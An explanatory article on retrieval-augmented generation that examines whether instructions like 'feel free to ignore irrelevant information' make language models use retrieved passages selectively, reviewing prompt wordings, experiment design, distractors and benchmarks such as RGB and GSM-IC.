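# Do language models use retrieved material selectively when told they may ignore what is irrelevant?

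## Retrieved material and the permission to ignore it

A language model answers using what it learned in training and its prompt, which is all the text it reads before it starts to write. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds text that seems relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt. A company can use RAG to have a model answer from the company's own manuals, or from news that appeared after the model's training ended.

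Some of the retrieved material is usually useless for the question, so many developers add an instruction such as "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". The useless text stays in the prompt, and the model still processes it. Given this permission, the model might ignore the useless passages and keep using the good ones, rely less on all of them, or behave exactly as before.

### From a store to a prompt

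The work begins before anyone asks a question. The developer cuts the documents into chunks and runs each chunk through an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a question arrives, the system runs it through the same embedding model and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie nearest to the question's. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, calls this a k-nearest neighbour search, where k is however many items the developer wants back. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity: for a query vector q and a chunk vector d,

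cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system ranks the chunks by this number and takes the top k. Nothing in the formula refers to the answer.

The last step is plain text substitution. AWS's *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud division, shows a prompt template with a slot for search results; the service fills the slot and sends the whole text to the model. The service returns up to five chunks by default, and a developer can raise the limit to 100, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*. The tutorial recommends a higher number when answers lack context, but each extra chunk ranks lower than the ones already in the prompt.

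Some systems retrieve material by keyword instead of vector search. OpenHands, a coding agent, loads written guidelines when certain keywords appear in the conversation, according to its *Microagents Overview*. A keyword can appear in a conversation about something else, so the loaded guidelines may be irrelevant.

### Why useless items arrive

The simplest reason is that the search looks for a fixed number of neighbours, k, and even the nearest may be far from the query. Elastic's *Build search queries* warns that the search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors", so if a filter removes every relevant document, the search returns irrelevant ones, however distant. Elastic's remedy is a minimum similarity, below which the system returns nothing.

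A threshold helps only as far as similarity tracks usefulness, which it doesn't always do. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, trace the distinction between topical relevance and utility to a 1971 paper by William Cooper. A document is topically relevant if its subject matches the subject of the query, and it has utility if it helps with the task. Search research has mostly optimised for relevance because relevance is easier to label, but a document can be on topic and still not improve a model's answer. For example, a page about a bridge's architect doesn't help someone who asks when the bridge opened, although it will score well on similarity.

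*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) turns this into a definition. The utility of a passage d, for a model L and a question q, is

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

that is, the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage at all. The second term scores the closed-book answer, the one the model gives from trained knowledge alone. The paper counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected string, so on a single question accuracy is 0 or 1 and u can take three values. It is +1 if the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one and −1 if it does the reverse. It is 0 if nothing changes, and that includes the case where the passage holds the right answer but the model knew it anyway. Usefulness on this definition belongs to a passage and a model together. A retriever that compares only the question with the passage has no access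 to half of what decides it. Zhang and colleagues add a further complication, which is that a passage's worth can depend on its neighbours: the same paragraph may be redundant in one set and supply the missing step in another.

A distractor is material in the prompt that does not help with the task. A hard negative is a distractor that closely resembles useful material, for example by sharing its topic or names. Similarity search often retrieves hard negatives.

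Distractors are a different problem from false text, which addresses the question but answers it wrongly, so a model that judged only relevance would have good reason to keep it. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) score resistance to factual errors and resistance to noise as two different abilities in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. Distractors also differ from hidden commands, which an attacker plants in a page or file in the hope that the model will obey them. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* treats these commands as a security problem.

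### Passages, worked examples and memories

Retrieved material usually consists of passages of text. In the AWS tutorial, a user asks for a list of the risks facing a company called Octank Financial, and the system retrieves chunks of made-up annual reports from its store. Passages like these supply facts, and a useless passage is one whose facts are about something else.

A worked example shows a model a method. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts a solved problem before the one to be answered. In the solved problem, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and a step-by-step solution shows that they have 12 together. In the new problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that take 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The facts about apples don't help with the new problem, but the habit of writing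 out intermediate steps carries over. Shi and colleagues chose their example by hand, while a retrieval system would pick one from a store of solved problems because it looks like the new problem, and problems that look alike can need different methods. Ignoring an unhelpful example therefore means not imitating its method, which may well be harder than leaving out a fact.

User memories are notes that an assistant keeps about a person between conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned being vegetarian; the stored note lets the assistant suggest suitable recipes weeks later. The same note is useless when the user asks for help with a tax form. Memories are "retrieved" only in a loose sense, because many assistants don't search for relevant ones. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, the usual design pastes all the notes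 into the prompt at the start of every conversation, whatever the topic. The model then has to do all the selection itself. Many people use such systems, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list memory as on by default for the free and individual paid plans of its assistant, Claude.

### Permission, condition, restriction

Developers put their instruction about retrieved material either in the template that surrounds the material or in the system prompt, the operator's standing text that the model reads before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the system prompt in the Claude apps includes the current date and instructions such as putting code snippets in Markdown.

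The wordings fall into three families. They differ most in what the model should do when all of the material is useless.

Permission to ignore irrelevant material doesn't require the model to do anything. The wording goes back at least to Shi and colleagues, whose prompt asked the model to solve grade school maths problems and added, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Their experiment involved no retrieval. The irrelevant information was a sentence inside the problem, such as one about how far Jeanne's neighbour rides to the bus station each day, and removing it always left a complete problem. In a RAG system, if every passage is irrelevant, the model may ignore them all, but the instruction doesn't specify what it should do next. The model complies whether it gives a closed-book answer or abstains, meaning that it declines to answer.

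A conditional instruction tells the model to use retrieved material only if it is relevant. A well-written one also includes a fallback for when it isn't. LlamaIndex, a software framework for building RAG systems, has a default template for cases where the model already has a draft answer and receives further material. The template, printed in LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization*, ends with such a fallback: "If the context isn't useful, return the original answer." The version for chat models adds "When in doubt, just repeat the original answer." A model that follows this line will keep its original answer in every doubtful case, even though some of the new material in those cases will be good.

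A restriction, or context-only instruction, confines the model to the supplied text to stop it from inventing things. A template in Aalto University's *Knowledge, Retrieval, and Evaluation*, a programming course, tells the model to answer "using only the supplied context", not to use outside knowledge, and to admit when the context is insufficient. When the material is useless, the model should abstain even if it knows the answer. A restriction still calls for selection, since a model given five passages has to find the one that matters, but it rules out the closed-book answer that a permission allows.

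An example in LlamaIndex's documentation shows how this instruction can change an answer. The question is "Who is Joe Biden?", and the store contains only an essay by the investor Paul Graham, which doesn't help. Under the default restriction, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini replied that the provided information held no details about Joe Biden. (The reply broke another rule in the same prompt, which forbids any mention of the context.) When the documentation swaps in a template that invites the model to use both the context and its own knowledge, the model wrote two paragraphs of biography. The essay had no visible effect on either answer, so the model apparently recognised both times that it was useless, and the instruction changed what the model fell back on. The second reply also shows that closed-book answers can be out of date, because it describes Biden as the sitting president, which was true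 when the model was trained. This is one question put to one 2024 model, and the essay is so unrelated to the question that it is an easier test than hard negatives, which are more easily mistaken for an answer.

Real prompts often combine instructions from different families, which makes experiments harder to interpret. One prompt by Amamou and colleagues includes the line "If a document contains irrelevant or noisy information, ignore it", which is an order, whereas Shi and colleagues gave the model permission. The same prompt also includes an instruction to refuse when the documents do not contain enough information. If a model does better with this prompt, either instruction could be the reason.

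### What developers have published

Most published default prompts for retrieved passages restrict the model to the supplied text. LlamaIndex's main question-answering template reads "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query." The default in the AWS tutorial has the model answer "using only information from the search results" and, if they do not contain the answer, state that it could not find an exact one. Aalto University's *Reference texts and retrieval augmented generation* describes such an instruction as typical of RAG systems. LlamaIndex's template for revising a draft uses a conditional instruction. None of these defaults contains a bare permission in the style of Shi and colleagues, so experiments that test that phrase may have little bearing on a product whose prompt forbids outside knowledge.

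The research prompt of Shi and colleagues is still the clearest published wording for worked examples, but its permission to ignore irrelevant material covers the question, with no mention of the example that follows.

Consumer assistants are harder to inspect, but Anthropic publishes the core system prompt of its Claude apps. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, is printed in English on Anthropic's Russian-language page *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). It has no rule about irrelevant passages. The closest instruction is about searching for extra tools and missing context about the user: "if nothing relevant comes back, respond normally." This gives the model a fallback for an empty search, but not for one that returns junk.

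The core prompt is also only part of what the model reads. The programmer Simon Willison keeps an archive of these prompts, and in September 2026 he asked the newer Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule he could not find in the published text. The model replied that the app adds further blocks after the core prompt, including notes on memory and guidelines for web search. Willison concluded in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that Anthropic leaves crucial portions unpublished. His evidence is the model's own description of its prompt, which is suggestive but weaker than a copy of the text would be. Researchers studying memory prompts mostly work from versions that outsiders have extracted by getting an assistant to repeat its instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues based their test prompt on such extractions.

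### Selective use and blanket discounting

Developers want models to use retrieved material selectively, so that relevant material improves the answer and irrelevant material does not change it. For example, if the retrieved material shows that a user is vegetarian, the model should leave lamb out of its dinner suggestions but should not mention diet when the user asks about taxes.

An instruction to ignore irrelevant material can also produce blanket discounting, in which the model relies less on all retrieved material, useful or not. Tests that use only useless passages can miss this. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with no material, 85 with a helpful passage and 50 with a useless one. An instruction that produced perfectly selective use would raise the 50 to 60 and leave the 85 unchanged. One that produced blanket discounting might raise the 50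 to 58 but lower the 85 to 70. Anyone who tested only with useless passages would see gains of 10 and 8 points, and would probably call both instructions a success.

This is why a test needs helpful material as well as distractors, whatever its scoring method. Pulipaka and colleagues designed their 500-case benchmark with this problem in mind. 400 of the cases check whether stored memories affect answers when they should not, and a model that disregarded every memory would do very well on them. The same model would fail the other 100 cases, which need a memory for a good answer.

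## How selective use is measured

The 100 control cases in Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark can identify a model that disregards every memory, but they can't measure the effect of telling a model it may ignore irrelevant material. To measure that, an experimenter has to ask the same model the same questions with and without the instruction. The full design has five conditions: no retrieved material, relevant material and irrelevant material, all without the instruction, and then relevant material and irrelevant material with it.

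Two differences summarise the results:

gain = accuracy with relevant material − accuracy with no material

harm = accuracy with no material − accuracy with irrelevant material

Gain is the average utility, as defined earlier, of the relevant passages, and harm is the negative of the average utility of the irrelevant passages. A model that uses passages selectively keeps the gain and brings harm close to zero, while a model that discounts all passages reduces both.

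### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with no material. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | No material | Relevant material | Irrelevant material | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 85 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Instruction A | 60 | 84 | 56 | 24 | 4 |
| Instruction B | 60 | 66 | 58 | 6 | 2 |

On a test with distractors alone, B would score higher than A, 58% to 56%. But B also loses 19 of the 25 points gained from relevant material, which indicates blanket discounting. A shows selective use, because it avoids 11 of the 15 points of harm from distractors and loses only one point of the gain from relevant material.

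The better instruction for a product also depends on how often its search finds something useful. If a share s of questions comes with relevant material and the rest come with distractors, overall accuracy is 85s + 45(1 − s) with no instruction, 84s + 56(1 − s) with A and 66s + 58(1 − s) with B. A beats B whenever s is above 10%. But B beats no instruction whenever s is below about 41%, so a developer with a poor search engine could measure a real improvement from the model discounting all retrieved material and mistake it for selective use.

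The choice of questions limits how much harm or gain can be measured. Retrieved passages can lower accuracy only on questions the model would answer correctly without them, and can raise it only on the rest. Strong models therefore have little room for gain. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 answered 912 of 1,000 English medical exam questions correctly without documents, so no passage could have raised its accuracy by more than 8.8 points. On questions about events after a model's training, accuracy without documents is near zero, so measured harm is also near zero, however easily the model is distracted.

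Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In the invented example, the fall from 60 to 45 could mean that 15 right answers became wrong, or that 20 became wrong while 5 wrong ones became right. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), which is about systems whose document store has grown, warns of this problem. It adds that comparisons based on a single run overstate effects, because a model's answers vary from run to run anyway. Experimenters should therefore track each question across all the conditions and repeat the runs. They should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, since either can lower the number of right answers.

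### Experiments that come close

Zhou and colleagues' experiment has most of what is needed to measure selective use. They gave fifteen models either a passage that supported the right answer or the same passage with one statement edited to support a wrong one, and tested each version under two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the "primary source of truth", even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one began "You may use the documents when helpful" and told the model to prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The main score is how often a model switched to the planted wrong answer, as a percentage of the questions it had answered correctly without documents.

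The strict instruction produced more switching in every comparison, by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average across three question sets. GPT-5.6 switched on about 20% of trivia questions under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. In a separate check on 500 questions with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a good passage corrected an answer that the model had gotten wrong closed-book. The strict instruction raised harmful switching by 14.0 and 9.7 points with no detectable increase in corrections, although a sample of this size could easily miss a small one.

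However, the passages in this experiment were false, not irrelevant. The soft instruction is a rule for settling conflicts, and an irrelevant passage creates no conflict.

Other experiments include irrelevant material. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) gives a model either no document or a single one that is relevant, distracting or random. It also has a condition closer to ordinary use, with one relevant document among three that don't help. This mixed condition is useful because a model might cope with a single useless passage but still pick the wrong one out of four. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark for techniques that change how models use context, tests them on 11 models with helpful, conflicting and irrelevant text. Its main test set from one source has 2,499 items, a third of each kind, which is enough to show whether a technique that helps with one kind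 of text hurts with another.

### How experimenters make distractors

The easiest distractor to make is random text, either a passage from elsewhere in the collection or filler such as strings of numbers. A random passage simulates a search that found nothing relevant but still returned its k nearest neighbours. It is also the mildest test. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which random passages did not lower answer quality, but passages that only looked relevant did.

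One way to test selective use is to corrupt real search results. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) simulated an unreliable search engine by replacing each retrieved chunk with a random one, with a probability of 10, 20 or 30%. The number of chunks stayed the same, so the prompt did not grow with the corruption. Answers got worse as the corruption increased. But a replacement can remove the only chunk that contains the answer, so a worse answer may reflect missing evidence rather than distraction.

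Models can lose much more accuracy when retrieval misses needed material than when it returns everything needed along with extra material. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, compares models given only the needed pages with models given the top three search results. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models it tested scored 35 to 39 points lower with the search results when a needed page was missing, and 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when every needed page was there. A corruption experiment that reports only overall accuracy combines these two losses.

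Hard negatives simulate the mistakes of a good search engine, which are passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. Researchers usually make them by running a real search, keeping the top-ranked passages and discarding any that contain the answer. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues found at least one highly distracting passage near the top of the results for over 60% of queries. *The Distracting Effect* supports an earlier finding that irrelevant passages from strong retrievers mislead models more than those from weak ones, presumably because a strong retriever's mistakes look more like answers. A test with random text will therefore tend to understate the harm irrelevant passages do in a product with good search.

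### The RGB benchmark

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), an early and still useful example of testing with hard negatives. RGB has 600 base questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions from recent news, so that the models would be unlikely to know the answers already. They then searched the web for each question and separated the results that contained the answer from those that didn't, which became the "noisy" documents. For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, a noisy document might be a report on the 2021 prize.

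In the noise-robustness task, the model has to find an answer in five documents. The share of noisy documents (those without the answer) rises from 0 to 0.8, so at the hardest setting only one of the five contains the answer. The score is the percentage of replies that contain the expected answer. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, scored 96.33% in English with no noise and 76.00% at the hardest setting. Most of the drop came with the last increase in noise. In one error, a smaller model, ChatGLM2-6B, was asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022 and gave the revenue of the car business alone, $16.86 billion, instead of the total, $18.76 billion.

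In the rejection task, all the documents are noisy. The model passes if it declines to answer, using a set sentence about insufficient information in the documents.

RGB keeps the total at five documents, so each noisy document added replaces a good one. At the hardest setting, a model has one chance to find the answer instead of five, and some of the 20-point fall may come from losing that repetition rather than from harm caused by the noise. Tan, Jiao and colleagues argue more broadly in *PRGB Benchmark* that noise-robustness tests reveal too little about how a model uses its documents.

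RGB also can't isolate the effect of an instruction, since every run in a given language includes the same one. Its system prompt warns that documents may contain noisy or false information and tells the model when to refuse.

RGB's questions are also dated. When Amamou and colleagues ran its standard setup on GPT-4o mini, they found no decline in performance as noise increased, whereas GPT-3.5's performance had declined sharply. They suggest that knowledge from training helps the newer model answer despite the noise. This is plausible because the questions cover news from 2022 and 2023. A good score may therefore reflect remembered answers more than an ability to ignore noise.

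### Length and position

Adding a distractor makes the prompt longer, so a drop in accuracy might come from the added length rather than the distractor's content. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separates the two with a lookup task. The model has to supply a code given in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", which is surrounded by other text. When that text was neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stayed at or above 96% accuracy even when the prompt reached about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the filler was replaced by the same amount of other secret-code sentences, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

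Most of that drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, five models kept at least 97% accuracy when none of the competing sentences was about the river, but fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one was. A second code for the river contradicts the first, so it is not a distractor in the sense used here. An experimenter who includes a few contradictions among the distractors may mainly be measuring the effect of the contradictions.

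Added length can itself lower accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and to 36.0% with blank space of the same length. Liu recommends that any claim about length include a run with visible neutral text in the same positions. Such a run would also help in a study of instructions, because it shows how much of the harm comes from the distractors' content.

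*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with real passages. Two small models received one snippet with the answer and 19 hard negatives, 15 of which were then swapped for passages that the search had ranked far lower. Microsoft's Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time with the answer snippet alone, 24.5% with the hard negatives added and 30.5% after the swap, so the swap recovered 6 of the 28 lost points. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it recovered 4.5 of 29.5 points, which could be chance, although scores that give credit for partly correct answers showed a clearer recovery. With longer snippets, the recovery in exact answers disappeared.

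The rest of the loss cannot be attributed to length, because four hard negatives stayed in the prompt and the low-ranked passages may also distract a small model. The results may also not generalize well to current models, since GPT-6 Astra lost little on *VELD-QA* when its search results were complete. But a model's size and brand are poor predictors of how much it will lose. On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points with every needed page in the prompt, usually because it cited the right page but copied the wrong value from it.

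Models don't use all parts of a prompt equally well, so the position of a passage affects the results. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the same relevant passages helped most at the end of the retrieved text and least in the middle. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* tested four models with three types of distractor and found that the effect of position depends on the type of distractor and the number of documents, so an experimenter can't measure it once and subtract it. If the distractors always come first and the good passage always comes last, an effect of the layout may be mistaken for an effect of the instruction. Repantis and colleagues put the good snippet in a random place each time to stop position from favouring one condition.

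### "Irrelevant" passages that contain the answer

Experimenters often treat a passage as irrelevant because nobody has marked it as relevant. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in collections used to train search models. They had GPT-4o mini look for hard negatives (passages that resemble relevant ones but are treated as irrelevant) that in fact answered the question, and GPT-4o recheck what it found. More than half of the training items in MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, contained at least one such mislabelled passage, compared with about a third in Natural Questions and under 6% in HotpotQA. Each item has many hard negatives (25 on average in MS MARCO), so the share of mislabelled passages is much smaller than the share of affected items.

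Passages that are labelled irrelevant but contain the answer raise accuracy in the irrelevant condition, which makes the harm from irrelevant material look smaller than it is. They also make the instruction appear to improve selectivity when it has led the model to discard a good answer.

Discarding every passage that contains the answer's exact words removes the obvious cases but misses paraphrases. Muthyam points out that text matching can also label a useless chunk as relevant, because short answers such as "South" or "5,000" turn up in many unrelated chunks. Muthyam instead counted a chunk as relevant only if it came from the paragraph on which the question was based. This avoids accidental matches but still misses any other paragraph that gives the answer. For a test of a few hundred questions, people can feasibly read the distractors themselves, which is probably the best check.

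### Too few questions

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% on 100 questions this is 4.9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%. In the invented example, instruction A raised accuracy with distractors from 45% to 56%. If each condition used its own 100 questions, the standard error of that 11-point difference would be about 7 points, so the improvement would not be clearly distinguishable from chance. Using the same questions in every condition usually helps, because it removes differences in difficulty between question sets.

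Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had to work out how many test cases they need. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites work showing that a test collection needs at least about 200 topics (separate information needs) for reasonable statistical power.

The most direct evidence for RAG comes from Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), who set out in *Lost in the Evidence?* to reproduce earlier findings about the order and number of retrieved documents. They drew repeated samples of topics at several sizes and checked whether the same trends appeared each time. The choice of topics was a major source of variation, and a small set could hide or exaggerate an effect of document order. They used these samples to build a procedure for finding how many topics a study needs before its trends become stable.

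*Lost in the Evidence?* re-examined a recent industry study and got different results in places, which it attributed to choices such as the study's limited range of topics and its use of language models as judges. It also found that the effects of document order and context size depend strongly on the model and on the quality of the search, so results from experiments with hand-placed documents don't always carry over to real systems. The paper is not about instructions, but the effect of adding one sentence of instruction may well be smaller than the effect of reordering the documents. If so, measuring it would take at least as many topics as measuring the effect of order.

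### Judges and wordings

Most of these experiments score answers automatically, and the choice of scorer can change the result a lot. In RGB's rejection task, ChatGPT used the required refusal sentence for 24.67% of the English questions. When Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each reply was a refusal, whatever its wording, the figure rose to 45.00%. For the Chinese questions, it rose from 5.33% to 43.33%.

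Scorers that search for certain strings are a particular concern when testing instructions, because an instruction can change how a model phrases its answers. If it makes a model write "the passage about 2021 is not relevant" before answering, the scorer may register a change in accuracy when only the style has changed. Checking a sample by hand shows how serious the problem is. Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic scorer with human labels on 450 replies and found 94.2% agreement. Most of the errors came from alternative names, formatting and hedged answers.

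A study that uses only one wording of an instruction can't separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its phrasing. Zhou and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each of their instructions and reran part of the experiment on 300 questions with two models. The gap between the strict and soft instructions stayed between 10.8 and 11.6 points for one model and between 7.8 and 9.3 for the other. This suggests that the gap doesn't depend much on phrasing for their pair of instructions, which differ sharply in what they require. Permission to ignore irrelevant material requires much less, and its effect could depend more on whether the sentence reads "feel free to ignore", "ignore" or "use only if relevant".

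## Adding the instruction to problems with one irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues tested how much one irrelevant sentence could hurt a model's problem solving. They also tried several remedies, including telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information. Their test set, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), is still in use.

### One hundred problems and 58,052 variants

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. Shi and colleagues chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve, and inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The inserted sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. (This would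 make him 14 when Claire was born, but it doesn't affect the answer.)

The model answered 24 without the extra sentence, but with it subtracted 6 from 20 and answered 14. It made this mistake before it got to the father's age, so a distractor can cause an error that doesn't involve the distractor's number. In other problems, the model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When the problem also included her mother's monthly rent of $10, the model subtracted that too and answered $66.

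For each problem, the researchers wrote four sentence templates on the problem's topic and four on something else, such as shoe sizes. Most templates had a slot for a name and a slot for a number. The name could be a stranger's or refer to someone close to a character, such as "Jeanne's sister", and the number could be similar in size to those in the problem or very different. Filling the slots in every combination gave 58,052 variants. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers, and reworded questions that had become ambiguous. For example, in "How many cherry saplings does she have left?", "she" is unclear once the problem mentions both Kim and Kim's mother. To save money, they ran their tests on a random 4,000 variants, about 40 for each original problem.

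### Micro, macro and normalised accuracy

GSM-IC has two main scores:

micro accuracy = variants solved / variants tested

macro accuracy = original problems with every tested variant solved / original problems

Micro accuracy is the ordinary percentage of right answers. Macro accuracy measures consistency by counting a problem as solved only if the model solves all of its roughly 40 variants. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 less than 2% of the time. Macro accuracy also depends on the number of variants tested per problem, so macro figures from different test sets aren't comparable.

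Normalised accuracy is either score divided by the accuracy on the 100 original problems. This adjusts for some prompting methods being weaker to begin with. For example, a method that solves 44% of the originals and 29% of the variants has a normalised micro accuracy of about 66%.

### What the instruction changed

Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that have since been retired, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, with four kinds of prompt. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback to follow instructions better. A chain-of-thought prompt contains a worked example with its intermediate steps. A least-to-most prompt contains an example that splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in turn. A program prompt contains an example solved in Python code. The zero-shot prompt contains no example and only asks the model to think step by step.

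The instruction went at the top of the prompt, before any examples. It began with "Solve grade school math problems," followed by the "feel free to ignore" sentence. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and prompt | Original problems | Micro, no instruction | Micro, with instruction | Macro, no instruction | Macro, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 6 | 15 |
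| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 18 | 25 |
| code-davinci-002, program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 5 | 6 |
| code-davinci-002, zero-shot | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 9 | 12 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 5 | 5 |

With chain-of-thought prompting on code-davinci-002, the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 22.6 points, and the instruction recovered 5.4 of them, about a quarter. With least-to-most prompting, it recovered 3.1 of 16.5 points. The macro scores improved more in relative terms, but the best was only 25%, so the model still got at least one variant wrong for three quarters of the problems.

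The instruction helped text-davinci-003 no more than it helped the older model, although text-davinci-003's training should have made it more responsive to instructions. With least-to-most prompting, text-davinci-003's micro accuracy rose by 0.4 points and its macro accuracy stayed at 5%.

The 22.6-point loss may come partly from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only problems that some method had solved, and a model will have solved some of those by luck. Almost any change to the wording could turn those right answers into wrong ones. The same chain-of-thought prompt solved 95% of the selected problems but only about 60% of all GSM8K problems. The selection doesn't bias the comparison between prompts with and without the instruction, since the researchers tested both on the same variants.

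A more serious concern is that the 4,000 variants come from only 100 problems, so they are not independent tests. If a problem is hard for a model, the model will tend to fail many of its variants. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reanalysed GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that also takes 100 GSM8K problems and makes 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. The original study reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions. When Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of those models and accounted for the difficulty shared by versions of the same problem, only 8 showed a statistically significant change. Their reanalysis left out the GSM-Symbolic problems that contain irrelevant clauses.

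Shi and colleagues give no margins of error for GSM-IC. If they had tested the prompts with and without the instruction on separate sets of 100 problems, the standard error would be about 4 points for the 9-point rise in macro accuracy under chain of thought, and nearly 6 points for the 7-point rise under least-to-most. They used the same problems for both, which probably makes the true errors smaller. Micro accuracy also rose in all six rows of the table, so the instruction probably helped these models, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

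### Isolating the permission

The instruction has two sentences, and the first could have caused the improvement by telling the model what kind of task to expect. Shi and colleagues therefore tried "Solve grade school math problems." on its own. It made no significant difference, so they attribute the improvement to the second sentence, which tells the model it may ignore irrelevant information. They report this control in a single remark, without figures.

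The control still doesn't show whether the instruction helps because it permits the model to ignore things or because it hints that the problem may contain something irrelevant. In GSM-IC that hint was always correct. A prompt that included "Some questions contain irrelevant information" without the permission might have worked equally well. The difference would matter in a product that uses search, where the hint is often wrong because the search has found only useful passages.

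The benefit also depended on the rest of the prompt. The main experiments used a single worked example, but Shi and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt with four, which did better on ordinary GSM8K problems (66.3% against 60.3%). With one example, the instruction raised micro accuracy on GSM-IC by a little over 5 points on both two-step and longer problems. With four examples, it raised each by 1.2 points, so a developer with a more elaborate prompt shouldn't expect the 5-point gain. The researchers suggest that the longer prompt leads to some overfitting, meaning that the model sticks too closely to the pattern of the examples.

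### Distractors, examples and voting

The type of irrelevant sentence affected accuracy more than the instruction did. With chain of thought on code-davinci-002, micro accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was about someone connected to a character rather than a stranger (68.3% against 76.6%), and slightly lower when its number was similar in size to the real ones rather than very different (70.2% against 74.6%). This fits the later findings on hard negatives in retrieval. The breakdown covers only prompts without the instruction, so the instruction's 5.4-point gain could have come mostly from off-topic sentences, such as those about shoe sizes, which are easy to recognise as irrelevant.

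Shi and colleagues also tried putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example. They added "Liz has 4 peaches" to a problem about apples and left the solution unchanged, so that the example showed how to ignore an irrelevant fact. With chain-of-thought prompts, this raised micro accuracy on code-davinci-002 from 72.4% to 76.8%, nearly as large a gain as the instruction gave. With program prompts, it raised accuracy from 54.4% to 62.2%, a much larger gain than the instruction gave. Adding the instruction as well raised accuracy by only another 1 to 2 points, which suggests that the two methods largely fix the same errors.

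Examples with distractors can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), researchers added irrelevant numbers to worked examples but kept the solutions correct. On the more complex of two sets of maths problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when every example contained such numbers, while the larger Llama-2-13B's stayed at about 56%. Examples meant to teach a model what to leave out may therefore confuse a small model.

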